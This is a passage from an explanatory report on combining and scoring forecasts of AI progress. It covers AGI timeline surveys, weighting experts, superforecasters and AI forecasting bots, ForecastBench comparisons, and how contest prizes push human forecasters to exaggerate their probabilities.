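Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 30%. The third panellist thinks AI will reach AGI either soon or not this century, which is a coherent view. With other answers, the product could be too low instead. The organisers can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before combining the results.

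The order of combining and conditioning matters for averages too. The three panellists' average chance of AGI is 29% by 2050 and 67% before 2100. Dividing the first by the second gives a 44% chance by 2050 if AGI comes before 2100. Averaging their conditional answers instead gives 57%, because the third panellist's answer gets full weight even though he thinks AGI before 2100 is unlikely.

LEAP's date of 2050 is later than AI Impacts' 2042, although two differences between the surveys should make it earlier. LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet in most respects, since it covers only non-physical work and lets the system cost up to five times as much as human labour. LEAP also asks for years at given probabilities, which produced the earlier dates in AI Impacts' surveys. The later date therefore suggests that LEAP's experts do expect slower progress than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed,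 but AI Impacts' figure isn't conditional on success before 2100, and LEAP's also depends on how quickly panellists would recognise AGI.

### Answers of "never" and dates with a cutoff

The two averages give very different results when some people think a milestone may never be reached. Suppose a third expert joins A and B and is certain that the milestone will never be reached. Probability averaging counts this forecast as a 0% chance for every year. The combined chance is 33% by 2035 and rises to 67% by 2070, where it stays.

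The quantile average has no finite date at any level. If an analyst replaces "never" with the year 3000, the combined median is 2363. If they use the year 10,000 instead, it is 4697. The median of the three experts' 50% years is 2060 in both cases.

If even one forecaster gives AGI only a 40% chance of ever arriving, the group has no quantile-averaged median, because AGI never reaches a 50% probability in that person's forecast.

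This problem arose in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks. The median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. When the question was about all occupations, the median was 70 years and the mean was 784,000. In a group of 400, a single answer of a million years adds 2,500 years to the mean.

The fitted curves hide answers of "never" in another way. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so AI Impacts' method assumes that every researcher expects the milestone to be reached eventually. The fixed-years version of the occupations question stopped at 2073, 50 years ahead, and half of its respondents gave a probability of 10% or less by then. They gave no answers for later years, so their contribution to the published date of 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

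LEAP's two-step question lets people say that AGI may not arrive this century, but readers then need both answers to work out the overall median. If P is the chance that the event happens before the cutoff, the overall median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/P, which is 62.5% when P is 80%. If the panel lowered its chance of AGI before 2100 to 60% and kept the same conditional dates, the headline median would still be 2050, but the overall median would move from about 2057 to some year after 2065. If the chance fell below 50%, there would be no overall median before 2100.

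## Whose forecasts should count for more: AI experts, superforecasters or AI models?

The rules so far give every forecaster the same weight. A weighted average lets some people count for more than others. If the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the two main versions are:

- Weighted mean: w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ
- Weighted average of log odds: w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ, converted back to a probability, where Lᵢ is the log odds of person i's forecast

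Counting the 80% forecast in the opening example twice raises the mean from 31% to 39% and the average of log odds from 25% to 33%. As long as no weight is negative, the result stays between the lowest and highest forecasts. Weights therefore help only if some forecasters are closer to the truth than others and organisers can tell which ones.

### Four ways to set the weights

The most direct way to weight forecasters is by their past scores. If their errors are independent and average zero, the best weight for each forecaster is proportional to 1/v, where v is the variance of that forecaster's errors. Brier scores don't measure v directly, because they also include uncertainty that nobody can avoid. Suppose two forecasters have average scores of 0.16 and 0.20. Weighting them by 1 divided by their score would give 56% and 44%. But if 0.15 of each score is unavoidable, the error variances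 are 0.01 and 0.05, and the best weights are 83% and 17%.

A cruder version gives equal weight to the top scorers and none to anyone else. Metaculus tested this in spring 2026 with bots, programs that use AI models to make forecasts. It ranked the bots on one set of questions, then compared teams of the highest-ranked bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 other questions. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the next tournament the top ten bots were almost level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 gave about 11% less probability to what happened.

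A second method, which David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed in 2015, measures how much each person improves the group:

contribution of person i = average of (group's Brier score without i − group's Brier score with i)

If the AI system in the opening example passes its test, the mean of all five forecasts scores 0.476. Without the person who said 80%, it would score 0.660, so that person contributes 0.184. If the system fails, the same person contributes −0.061. Budescu and Chen averaged each person's contributions over many questions and gave weight only to people whose average was positive. With 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 current events, these weights did better than both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. Unlike an ordinary score, this measure can rate a mediocre forecaster highly if her mistakes differ from everyone else's.

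Both methods need past forecasts. Roger Cooke's classical method instead gives experts test questions from their own field, to which the organisers already know the answers. Experts state a range for each answer, and the weights are

wᵢ proportional to Cᵢ × Iᵢ, or zero if Cᵢ is below a chosen minimum

Here C is higher when the share of true answers that fall inside the expert's ranges is closer to the share the expert expected, and I is higher when the ranges are narrower. Abigail Colson and Cooke compared these weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies, using some test questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. The classical method's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies. It is less clear how well such tests would work for AI forecasts, because someone can know the history of benchmark scores and still misjudge what comes next.

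The last method gives more weight to recent forecasts. For example, a forecast's weight can halve every h days, making it proportional to 2^(−a/h), where a is the forecast's age in days. In the comparison of rules on Metaculus questions, weighting by recency improved the Brier score more than switching from the worst of the three basic rules to the best. Recency may matter even more for AI, where a single result, such as METR's time-horizon estimate of May 2026, can make the previous day's forecasts out of date.

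### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

Weighting forecasters by past scores works only if accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied this in two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, each lasting six to eight months. When few questions had resolved, psychological tests helped predict who would do well, and intelligence was the most consistent predictor. As more questions resolved, past accuracy became the better predictor. This held on data not used to fit the models, and the resulting estimates of skill were useful as weights.

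Himmelstein and colleagues also found that simple average scores are not the best measure of skill. People choose which questions to answer and when, and a forecast is usually easier a week before the outcome than three months before. They therefore adjusted for timing. They also used item response theory, which test designers developed for school exams. In its standard form, a person with skill θ answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates. A good result on a question with a high a is stronger evidence of skill, so it counts for more.

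*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill. It sorts them into five categories, listed roughly from strongest to weakest: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour such as frequent updating, psychological tests, and expertise, which includes qualifications, publications and knowledge of the subject. It also cites evidence that who is in the crowd may affect accuracy more than how organisers combine the forecasts.

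On the 64 early yes/no questions about AI, Metaculus's weighted forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, had a Brier score 0.025 better than the community median's. It did no better than the median on AI questions about quantities and dates. The weights may not explain the lead on yes/no questions, because Metaculus also extremises this forecast, moving its probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

### The case for AI experts and the case for superforecasters

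AI experts know which methods researchers are trying and sometimes know results before publication, like the contestant who had known GPT-4's MMLU score for months. They also have a better record on the largest surprises. In the XPT, they assigned about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did to the AI results that occurred.

One reply is that those four results mostly reflect a single surprise. Experts also had no clear advantage in some other data. Across all 38 resolved XPT questions, the differences in accuracy between groups could have been due to chance. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster gave almost the same forecast for METR's time horizon, and both looked too low within weeks. Atanasov and Himmelstein's ranking is also evidence against weighting by expertise, although much of the research behind it comes from geopolitics, where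 experts may have less private information than engineers at an AI company.

Superforecasters have proved their skill on far more questions. The Good Judgment Project chose them after seasons that each lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, gives a more recent example, though the company sells superforecasts and so is not a neutral source. A week before the US Federal Reserve met in September 2025, the company's superforecasters were certain it would cut interest rates, while markets put the chance at a little over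 90%, and the cut came.

Superforecasters' skill in geopolitics may not carry over to AI. They usually start from how often similar events have happened and adjust a little for the present case. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that this may work worse for AI than reasoning from a broad theory, such as the claim that larger models keep improving. It reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. The post counts this forecast as another miss. But some of the experts its writer consulted saw no special problem with forecasting AI. They thought the misses since 2022 might be one large correlated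 error, and so weak evidence of how accurate forecasts will be over the next few years.

The table shows how much the combined forecast on two questions depends on the weight given to each group. Each combined forecast comes from a weighted average of the log odds of the groups' XPT medians.

| Weight on experts | Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
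|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.6% | 3% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 3.2% | 0.64% |
| 0% | 2.3% | 0.38% |

An AI system did win gold, so giving experts all the weight would have been best, but even that would have put the probability at only 8.6%, because weighting can't remove an error that both groups share. On extinction, the choice of weights can change the combined forecast eightfold, and there is no outcome to show which weights are right.

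Organisers can set each group's weight without meaning to. If they average the forecasts of 300 experts and 30 superforecasters together, the experts get 91% of the weight. They can make the choice explicit by combining each group's forecasts first and then averaging the two results.

### Why a record on AI is thin

A forecaster's results on 20 AI questions may provide little more evidence than results on two unrelated ones. If any two questions' errors have a correlation of r, the effective number of questions is

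n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

This comes from the formula for partly shared errors, applied to questions instead of people. The average error over n correlated questions varies as much as the average error over this smaller number of independent questions.

| Number of questions | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

The effective number of questions can never exceed 1/r. If r is 0.5, asking a thousand more benchmark questions about the same period would add almost nothing. When comparing two forecasters, r is the correlation between the differences in their scores on different questions. It is probably high if one forecaster expects faster progress than the other, because a burst of progress would favour that forecaster on every benchmark. Questions about different years or different parts of AI should help more than extra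 benchmarks from the same year.

Even modest correlations between questions weaken the evidence that the Metaculus Prediction is more accurate than the community median. If the two typically differed by 10 percentage points and the 64 yes/no questions were independent, the Metaculus Prediction's lead of 0.025 would be about 2.3 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.1 between questions, the 64 would be equivalent to fewer than nine independent questions, and the lead would be less than one standard error.

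Estimated weights are worth using only with much more evidence than this. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors around the right probability, with variances of 0.02 and 0.04. The table shows the error of their weighted mean.

| Weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.0150 |
| Two-thirds on the better forecaster (the best weights) | 0.0133 |
| Two-thirds on the worse forecaster | 0.0200 |

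Favouring the wrong person does three times as much harm as favouring the right one does good, so these weights are worth using only if organisers are more than 75% sure who is better. On questions near even odds, the better forecaster needs to answer about 73 independent questions to have a 75% chance of having the better average score. The chance is about 64% after 20 questions and barely above 50% after two.

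It is therefore safer to weight people equally if their only record is on AI benchmarks, and to weight experts and superforecasters equally as groups. Superforecasters have answered enough questions to show skill, but mostly in another field. Organisers can also move only part of the way from equal weights to the estimated weights, and go further as results from different years accumulate. There is a stronger case for dropping clearly bad forecasters, as the results for teams of bots suggest, because it takes fewer questions to detect large differences in skill.

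### Have AI models caught up with superforecasters?

AI models can forecast thousands of questions cheaply, so they can build a long track record faster than any person. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest comparison with people, ForecastBench. Each round has 250 "market" questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and 250 "dataset" questions that a program generates from data such as economic statistics and share prices.

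In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In tests of whether each system was as accurate as superforecasters, the best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The institute noted that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially.

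Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts date from July 2024. Superforecasters made them mostly alone and updated them little, although they normally work in teams and revise often. Alur and colleagues report that the survey had an average of only eight superforecasters per question. The newer AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

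A second objection concerns the market questions, where forecasters are given the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), then compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date, which ForecastBench uses to measure difficulty. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than that price and none was significantly better.

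Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to clearly beating the market. Their Brier scores were better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017, and both differences would be statistically significant if they were the only ones tested. But the superforecasters' figure is based on 57 resolved questions, and, like Cassi's system, they had seen the market price before forecasting.

Dominus also calculated how much seeing the market price raises a model's score. On ForecastBench's 100-point index, always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 71. For these models, most of the apparent skill on market questions came from the market. Cassi's 76.6 and the superforecasters' 75.6 are therefore better compared with 71 than with 50.

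Metaculus's tournaments avoid the copying problem because organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2025, the professionals gave about 22% more probability to what happened than the best bot team did. By spring 2026, the difference was about 1%, and it was even smaller in summer. Neither 2026 difference was statistically significant. Individual professionals still held most of the top places, though the number who beat every bot fell from nine out of ten in spring to four in summer, according to Wilson.

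AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, in September 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, likens such contests to exhibition matches rather than strict tests. Overall, the evidence suggests that the best AI systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters on short-term questions across a mix of subjects.

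None of these comparisons has a separate score for AI progress. AI is one of 17 categories in Metaculus's tournament, and the sample questions are about events such as a stock market filing by OpenAI. A bot can do well on such questions and still make the same errors about benchmarks as the superforecasters.

### What AI models add to a pool

An AI model can improve a combined forecast even if it is less accurate than the other forecasters in the combination. Alur and colleagues tested this with 1,610 forecasts on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics, and AI and technology. They chose the weights that gave the best Brier score and measured the combination's accuracy by leaving out each forecast in turn.

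| Questions | AI system | Market price | Mixture | Weight on AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 prediction markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |

On the first set, the AI system was less accurate than the market, but adding it still improved the forecast. For two forecasts with mean squared errors v₁ and v₂, and an average product of errors c, the best weight on the first is

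(v₂ − c)/(v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

The figures for the first set imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the two forecasts' errors. If the correlation had been above 0.94, the AI system should have been given no weight. On the second set, the mixture was worse than the AI system alone.

The weights were also uncertain. The 95% interval for the AI system's weight ran from 12% to 47% on the first set and from 42% to 100% on the second. The 1,610 forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because they cover each market on five dates. If errors on the same market have a correlation of 0.5, five forecasts provide as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones, and the whole set as much as about 540.

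If AI models make the same mistakes, adding many of them helps less than adding many people. By the formula for the effective number, ten bots whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as only 1.2 independent ones. High correlations are plausible because many bots use the same underlying models. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers, the ten highest-ranked respondents outside Metaculus all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

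Running one system repeatedly has similar limits. Before any other corrections, averaging ten runs of Alur and colleagues' system improved its Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.118 to 0.114, and most of the benefit came from the first few runs.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested whether weighting models' forecasts could make better use of the differences between models. He asked 15 models, without internet search, about 94 events that took place after their training data ended. The mean of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always saying 50%. Weights fitted to earlier questions reduced this to 0.241. The models with the largest weights, positive or negative, tended to be those whose errors differed most from the others', and a model's weight had almost no link to its accuracy.

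Answering 50% to every question, without using the models, would have scored 0.25 and achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. The weighted forecast beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its better average came from large gains on a minority of them. The models' training data may have included the answers to some of the earlier questions used to fit the weights. Douven found that market prices from before the models' training ended were about twice as accurate as the models.

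A panel that includes AI models could first combine all bots built on the same underlying model, then give that group a single share, so that 50 copies of one model couldn't outvote the people. This wouldn't correct an error that people and models have in common, and Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. Telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't solve this either. According to the researchers quoted there, the model just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.

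## Do contests reward honest probabilities?

The rules for combining forecasts take for granted that people report what they believe. Proper scoring rules give them a reason to, as long as they care about the score itself. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

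Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if q equals p. She therefore gets the best expected score by reporting p.

Under the same formula, a small lie barely worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes 70% worsens it by 0.0001 if she reports 71% and by 0.01 if she reports 80%. A modest reward for something other than the score can outweigh a loss this small.

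### One prize for the best score

Imagine ten people who all believe that an AI system has a 70% chance of passing a test. The person with the best Brier score wins a prize, and the organisers break ties at random. The table shows one person's options if the other nine report 70%.

| Report | Chance of winning | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 0.2100 |
| 71% | 70% | 0.2101 |
| 69% | 30% | 0.2101 |

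A forecaster who reports 71% wins outright whenever the system passes, and even reporting 69% would win three times as often as reporting the true probability. The other nine forecasters can work this out too. If everyone moves to 71%, one of them can gain by reporting 72%. If all ten end up at 100%, one can drop to 99% and win alone whenever the system fails.

One stable outcome is for seven people to say 100% and three to say 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody can raise their chance by changing their answer. The mean of these ten false reports is still 70%, but the median is 100%, and the average of log odds is undefined.

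A single prize can also prevent the best forecaster from winning. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) give the example of an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win without exaggerating.

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied forecasters who care partly about a proper score and partly about beating a rival. They found that these forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%, which makes well-calibrated people look overconfident.

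More questions weaken the incentive to distort forecasts, because luck on any one question matters less. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which one contestant knew the right probability distribution for every question and had 30 rivals. Answering honestly put this contestant in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much above the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting two answers raised the figure to 17.3%. With about ten or more questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

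Even in longer contests, contestants can gain by gambling. In another of their simulations, with ten yes/no questions, some skilled forecasters took their answer closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. For an answer of exactly 50%, this improves the average Brier score over the ten questions by 0.025 if the guess is right and worsens it by 0.075 if it is wrong. The gamble worsens the score on average, but it produced more top-five finishes than any other strategy. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached the top five less often than any other group, including the unskilled one.

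Gambling is easier in contests about AI because the outcomes are related. On 20 questions with even odds, a contestant could report 60% for the faster outcome each time, which worsens the expected score by 0.01 per question. If the questions are independent, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the average score typically moves by about 0.02. If all 20 outcomes depend on whether one burst of progress happens, the average moves by about 0.1, nearly five times as much for the same expected loss.

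### A lottery that makes honesty the best strategy

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy in every case if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. They propose picking the winner by a lottery that gives better forecasters a higher chance of winning.

They adapted a payment rule from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, which pays each forecaster the difference between her own score and the others' average. She can't influence the part that the organisers subtract, so honesty remains her best strategy. If S is 1 minus the Brier score and there are n forecasters, the lottery gives person i this chance of winning a question:

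1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − average S of the others)

Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls with their relative score, and the chances always add up to 100%. For the five forecasts in the opening example, they are:

| Forecast | Chance of winning if the system passes | Chance of winning if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.2% | 24.2% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 24.0% |
| 20% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
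| 40% | 24.8% | 20.3% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 8.3% |

If one of the ten people who believed 70% reported 71% instead, their chance of winning would now fall from 10% to 9.999%. An honest report gives the best chance, but only by a small margin. Even someone who reported 100% would have a 9.1% chance, so with a $10,000 prize, the lie would cost them $90 on average.

A contest with many questions works as follows:

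1. Everyone forecasts every question.
2. Once the outcomes are known, the organisers use the formula to calculate each person's chance of winning each question.
3. They draw one winner per question.
4. The prize goes to whoever won the most questions, with ties broken by lot.

Contestants can submit forecasts after some questions have resolved, but the organisers must not draw any winners until all the forecasts are in.

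Honesty is then the best strategy, whatever the other contestants report and however contestants feel about risk. Witkowski and colleagues assume that contestants care only about winning the prize. The score must also have upper and lower limits, which rules out the log score. Contestants must also believe that the questions are independent, so that nothing they learn about one question would change their forecast on another.

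AI questions often violate the last condition because their outcomes are related. In an extreme case, hundreds of questions always resolve the same way as each other. The person with the best odds then wins the most draws almost every time, so the contest again works like a single winner-take-all question.

In Witkowski and colleagues' version for related questions, the organisers pick one question at random and hold a lottery for that question alone. Honesty is still the best strategy, but with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. In a group of 100, even a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time.

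### What the lottery costs in accuracy

Even when questions are independent, the lottery is slow to identify the best forecaster. Suppose one of ten contestants has an average Brier score 0.05 better than everyone else's, which is a large lead. She has a 10.5% chance of winning each draw, while each of the others has a 9.9% chance. Over 100 questions, she wins 10.5 draws on average and each of the others wins 9.9, but luck typically moves each total by about three.

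Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no honest contest with one question and two forecasters can pick the better forecaster more often than theirs. They also prove that the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of independent questions grows, but their proof required the number of questions to grow roughly with the square of the number of contestants. Frongillo and colleagues showed that it only has to grow a little faster than the number of contestants, and proposed another method that needs even fewer questions. The table applies their formulas to 100 contestants, for a 95% chance of picking someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best contestant's.

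| Method | Number of questions that guarantees this |
|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone were honest | about 1,500 |
| One lottery per question | about 444,000 |
| Frongillo and colleagues' method | about 166,000 |

These numbers are enough in every case, so a typical contest would need fewer. But no contest about AI comes close to them, even though a margin of 0.1 is generous: it would allow a winner whose probabilities are typically off by about 30 percentage points when the best contestant's are exactly right.

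In the newer method, the organisers pick the winner at random, with each person's chance proportional to e^(η × total S). η controls how strongly the score affects the odds. If it is small, one question barely changes anyone's chance of winning, and exaggerating no longer helps. Contestants never gain by reporting a probability more than 4η from what they believe. For the target in the table, η is 0.0025, so a contestant's best report is within one percentage point of what they believe. However, with only 100 questions, a contestant whose average score is 0.1 better than a rival's would be 2.5% more likely to win, for example with a 10.25% chance against the rival's 10%.

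Organisers could avoid all this by paying everyone according to a proper score. They rarely do, according to Witkowski and colleagues, because a single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to pay.

### Skipping questions, copying the crowd and keeping quiet

If a site ranks people by their average Brier score, they can do better by skipping uncertain questions, even if they never misstate a probability. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. An AI contest scored this way would discourage its best forecasters from answering the most uncertain questions.

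Scoring forecasters against the crowd doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance, and a good forecaster knows it won't happen. Correcting the crowd would improve on its Brier score by only 0.0025. According to Sempere and Lawsen, good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so making this correction would lower her average lead.

Sites that add up scores instead of averaging them encourage people to answer every question, including those they know nothing about. Copying the crowd's mean forecast is a safe way to do this, because its Brier score is never worse than the average of the members' scores. One of the two researchers, then among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, thought that under the points system Metaculus used in 2021, copying the community median could put a new user in the top 100 within months. Copying also makes the crowd forecast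 slower to react to news, since people who copy rarely come back to update.

Competition gives people a reason to keep what they know to themselves. Metaculus's top ten forecasters commented on a median of about 9% of the questions they answered. After the first round of its $50,000 tournament on AI progress, the organisers required at least three comments from each participant. One leading forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time after realising that it was better not to share.

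Organisers could score a whole group on its combined forecast, so that members gain by informing each other. Lichtendahl and Winkler designed joint scoring rules with a similar aim and proved that they are proper. Sempere and Lawsen propose paying each person partly for the accuracy of the aggregate, but warn that the incentive to cooperate disappears if scores only determine each person's share of a fixed pool. Organisers would therefore have to let the total payout vary with the scores, so they couldn't set the budget in advance.

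A mistake in the scoring formula can do more damage than any of these incentives. In 2021, GJ Open averaged each person's score over the time a question had been open. Consider a question with a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving no after a year. If the answer is yes, the first two weeks count as the whole question. If it is no, they count for only 2/52 of it. The best report for those two weeks is

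0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

A forecaster who believed 10% would therefore have got the best expected score by saying 74%. Many AI questions have the same structure, such as whether a company will announce a certain result this year. Sempere and Lawsen show that the score becomes proper again if it is weighted by the question's planned length, regardless of when the question closes. Good Judgment told them that it had pointed out the flaw during the original tournaments, but that the other participants had voted against fixing it. The platform that superforecasters use has a proper score.

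### What Metaculus rewards now

Metaculus has since replaced its points with two scores. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance. The Peer score compares her with everyone else on the question and averages zero for each question. As in Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, subtracting other people's results doesn't change which probability is best for her to report.

The Peer Accuracy leaderboard averages scores across questions, which suits people who research a few questions deeply. It also favours people who look for questions the crowd has wrong and skip those it has about right. The Baseline Accuracy leaderboard sums scores, so it rewards answering many questions, and copying the crowd adds points wherever the crowd beats chance. In Prieto's data, the crowd beat chance by much less on AI questions, so people who want a high total may prefer other subjects.

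People can also earn medals for comments, based on how many of their comments other users upvoted. This gives them some reward for sharing information, although readers can upvote a persuasive comment that turns out to be wrong. Accuracy medals depend on rank, which brings back some of the incentive to gamble.

In tournaments with prize money, the payout formula can also reward gambling. If organisers divide the pool in proportion to the square of each person's total score, with nothing for negative totals, someone who expects 10 points would gain from a gamble that gives her 5 or 15 with equal probability. The squares of 5 and 15 average 125, compared with 100 for a certain 10, so the gamble raises her expected payout by about 25%. If organisers use the score itself instead of its square, she gains nothing from the gamble. But someone who expects a total of zero still gains from gambling,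 because a negative total pays the same as a zero.

### Do real contestants exaggerate?

The clearest case is Andrew Landgraf's win in a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site that runs machine learning competitions. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which won prizes. He doesn't say how far this moved his probabilities from what he believed, and one winner can't show how common the practice is.

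A top forecaster on another platform, CSET-Foretell, was almost as frank about a question on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. He wrote that a yes would earn him many points, while a no could come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score. The same reasoning applies to any question about whether AI will reach a milestone before a distant deadline.

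Sempere and Lawsen also looked at a GJ Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's probability was very high at first, which the faulty score would encourage. Sempere and Lawsen don't think forecasters exploited the flaw deliberately, and suggest they may have learned from their scores without noticing it. But this is a single question, and the crowd may just have overestimated the chance.

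Overconfidence is weak evidence that contestants exaggerate to win, because honest people are often overconfident too. Steinhardt's contestants were far too sure of their benchmark forecasts, but so was Samotsvety, which he paid separately for its forecast. The Good Judgment Project provides some evidence against widespread exaggeration, since it gave superforecasters a paid trip to a conference and its combined forecasts were still too close to 50%. This doesn't rule out exaggeration, because averaging can hide it in individual forecasts. The project also asked so many questions each season that its participants had less reason to gamble than people in a short contest.

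### When competition improves the average

Exaggeration can make the average of a group's forecasts more accurate, even though it makes the individual forecasts worse. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) analysed a contest in which people forecast a quantity and the closest forecast wins. Each contestant has both shared and private information. To stand out, contestants give extra weight to their private information, which makes the average of their forecasts more accurate than it would have been if they had forecast honestly.

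The reason is that honest forecasters all use the shared information, so averaging their forecasts doesn't reduce its error, while their private errors partly cancel. The table shows this for ten people who each have one private estimate and all see the same public estimate. The errors in these estimates are independent, and each has a variance of 1.

| Weight on private estimate | Error variance of one person | Error variance of the mean |
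|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.119 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 150% | 2.50 | 0.475 |

Moving from 50% to 75% makes each person's forecast less accurate but cuts the error variance of the group's mean by more than half. At 150%, people exaggerate so much that the mean is less accurate than the mean of honest forecasts.

For AI, the public estimate might come from a published benchmark trend, and the private ones from unpublished results at different companies. A contest could bring out information that an ordinary average would obscure. It would help much less if the private estimates also shared an error, for example because the companies all used the same flawed test. The ten people who believed 70% had no private information, so their exaggeration added nothing useful.

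*The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* gives a theoretical result and compares only simple averages. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts beat simple averaging and can make use of honest reports. In the example, an analyst who knew the public estimate could subtract its excess weight from the honest mean. This would lower the error variance to 0.091, slightly lower than in any row of the table.

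If a contest has already led forecasters to exaggerate, an organiser who extremises their combined forecast may overcorrect it. Suppose a group's honest combined forecast is 70%, and extremising it by a factor of 1.5 gives the right answer, 78%. If the contest leads the group to exaggerate by the same factor, their combined forecast is already 78%, and extremising it raises it to 87%. That adds 0.008 to the expected Brier score, more than the 0.0065 added by leaving an honest forecast at 70%.

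Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who knows how people exaggerate can adjust for it and remain well calibrated. In this example, the right factor would be 1, and it would be below 1 if people exaggerated further. But contestants can also withhold information, which makes their forecasts more independent and requires a larger factor. The safest way to choose the factor is to fit it to resolved forecasts that people made under the same prize rules and on a similar number of questions.

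## Does rewarding accuracy change what people report?

A reward for accuracy can make people work harder on a forecast or stop them giving answers meant to impress. It can also lead them to misreport because they misunderstand how the payment works. Extra effort mainly reduces noise, much of which averaging would remove anyway. Posturing and misunderstanding can shift a whole group's answers in the same direction, so they do more damage to a combined forecast. Few surveys or tournaments make it possible to separate these effects, but some experiments come close.

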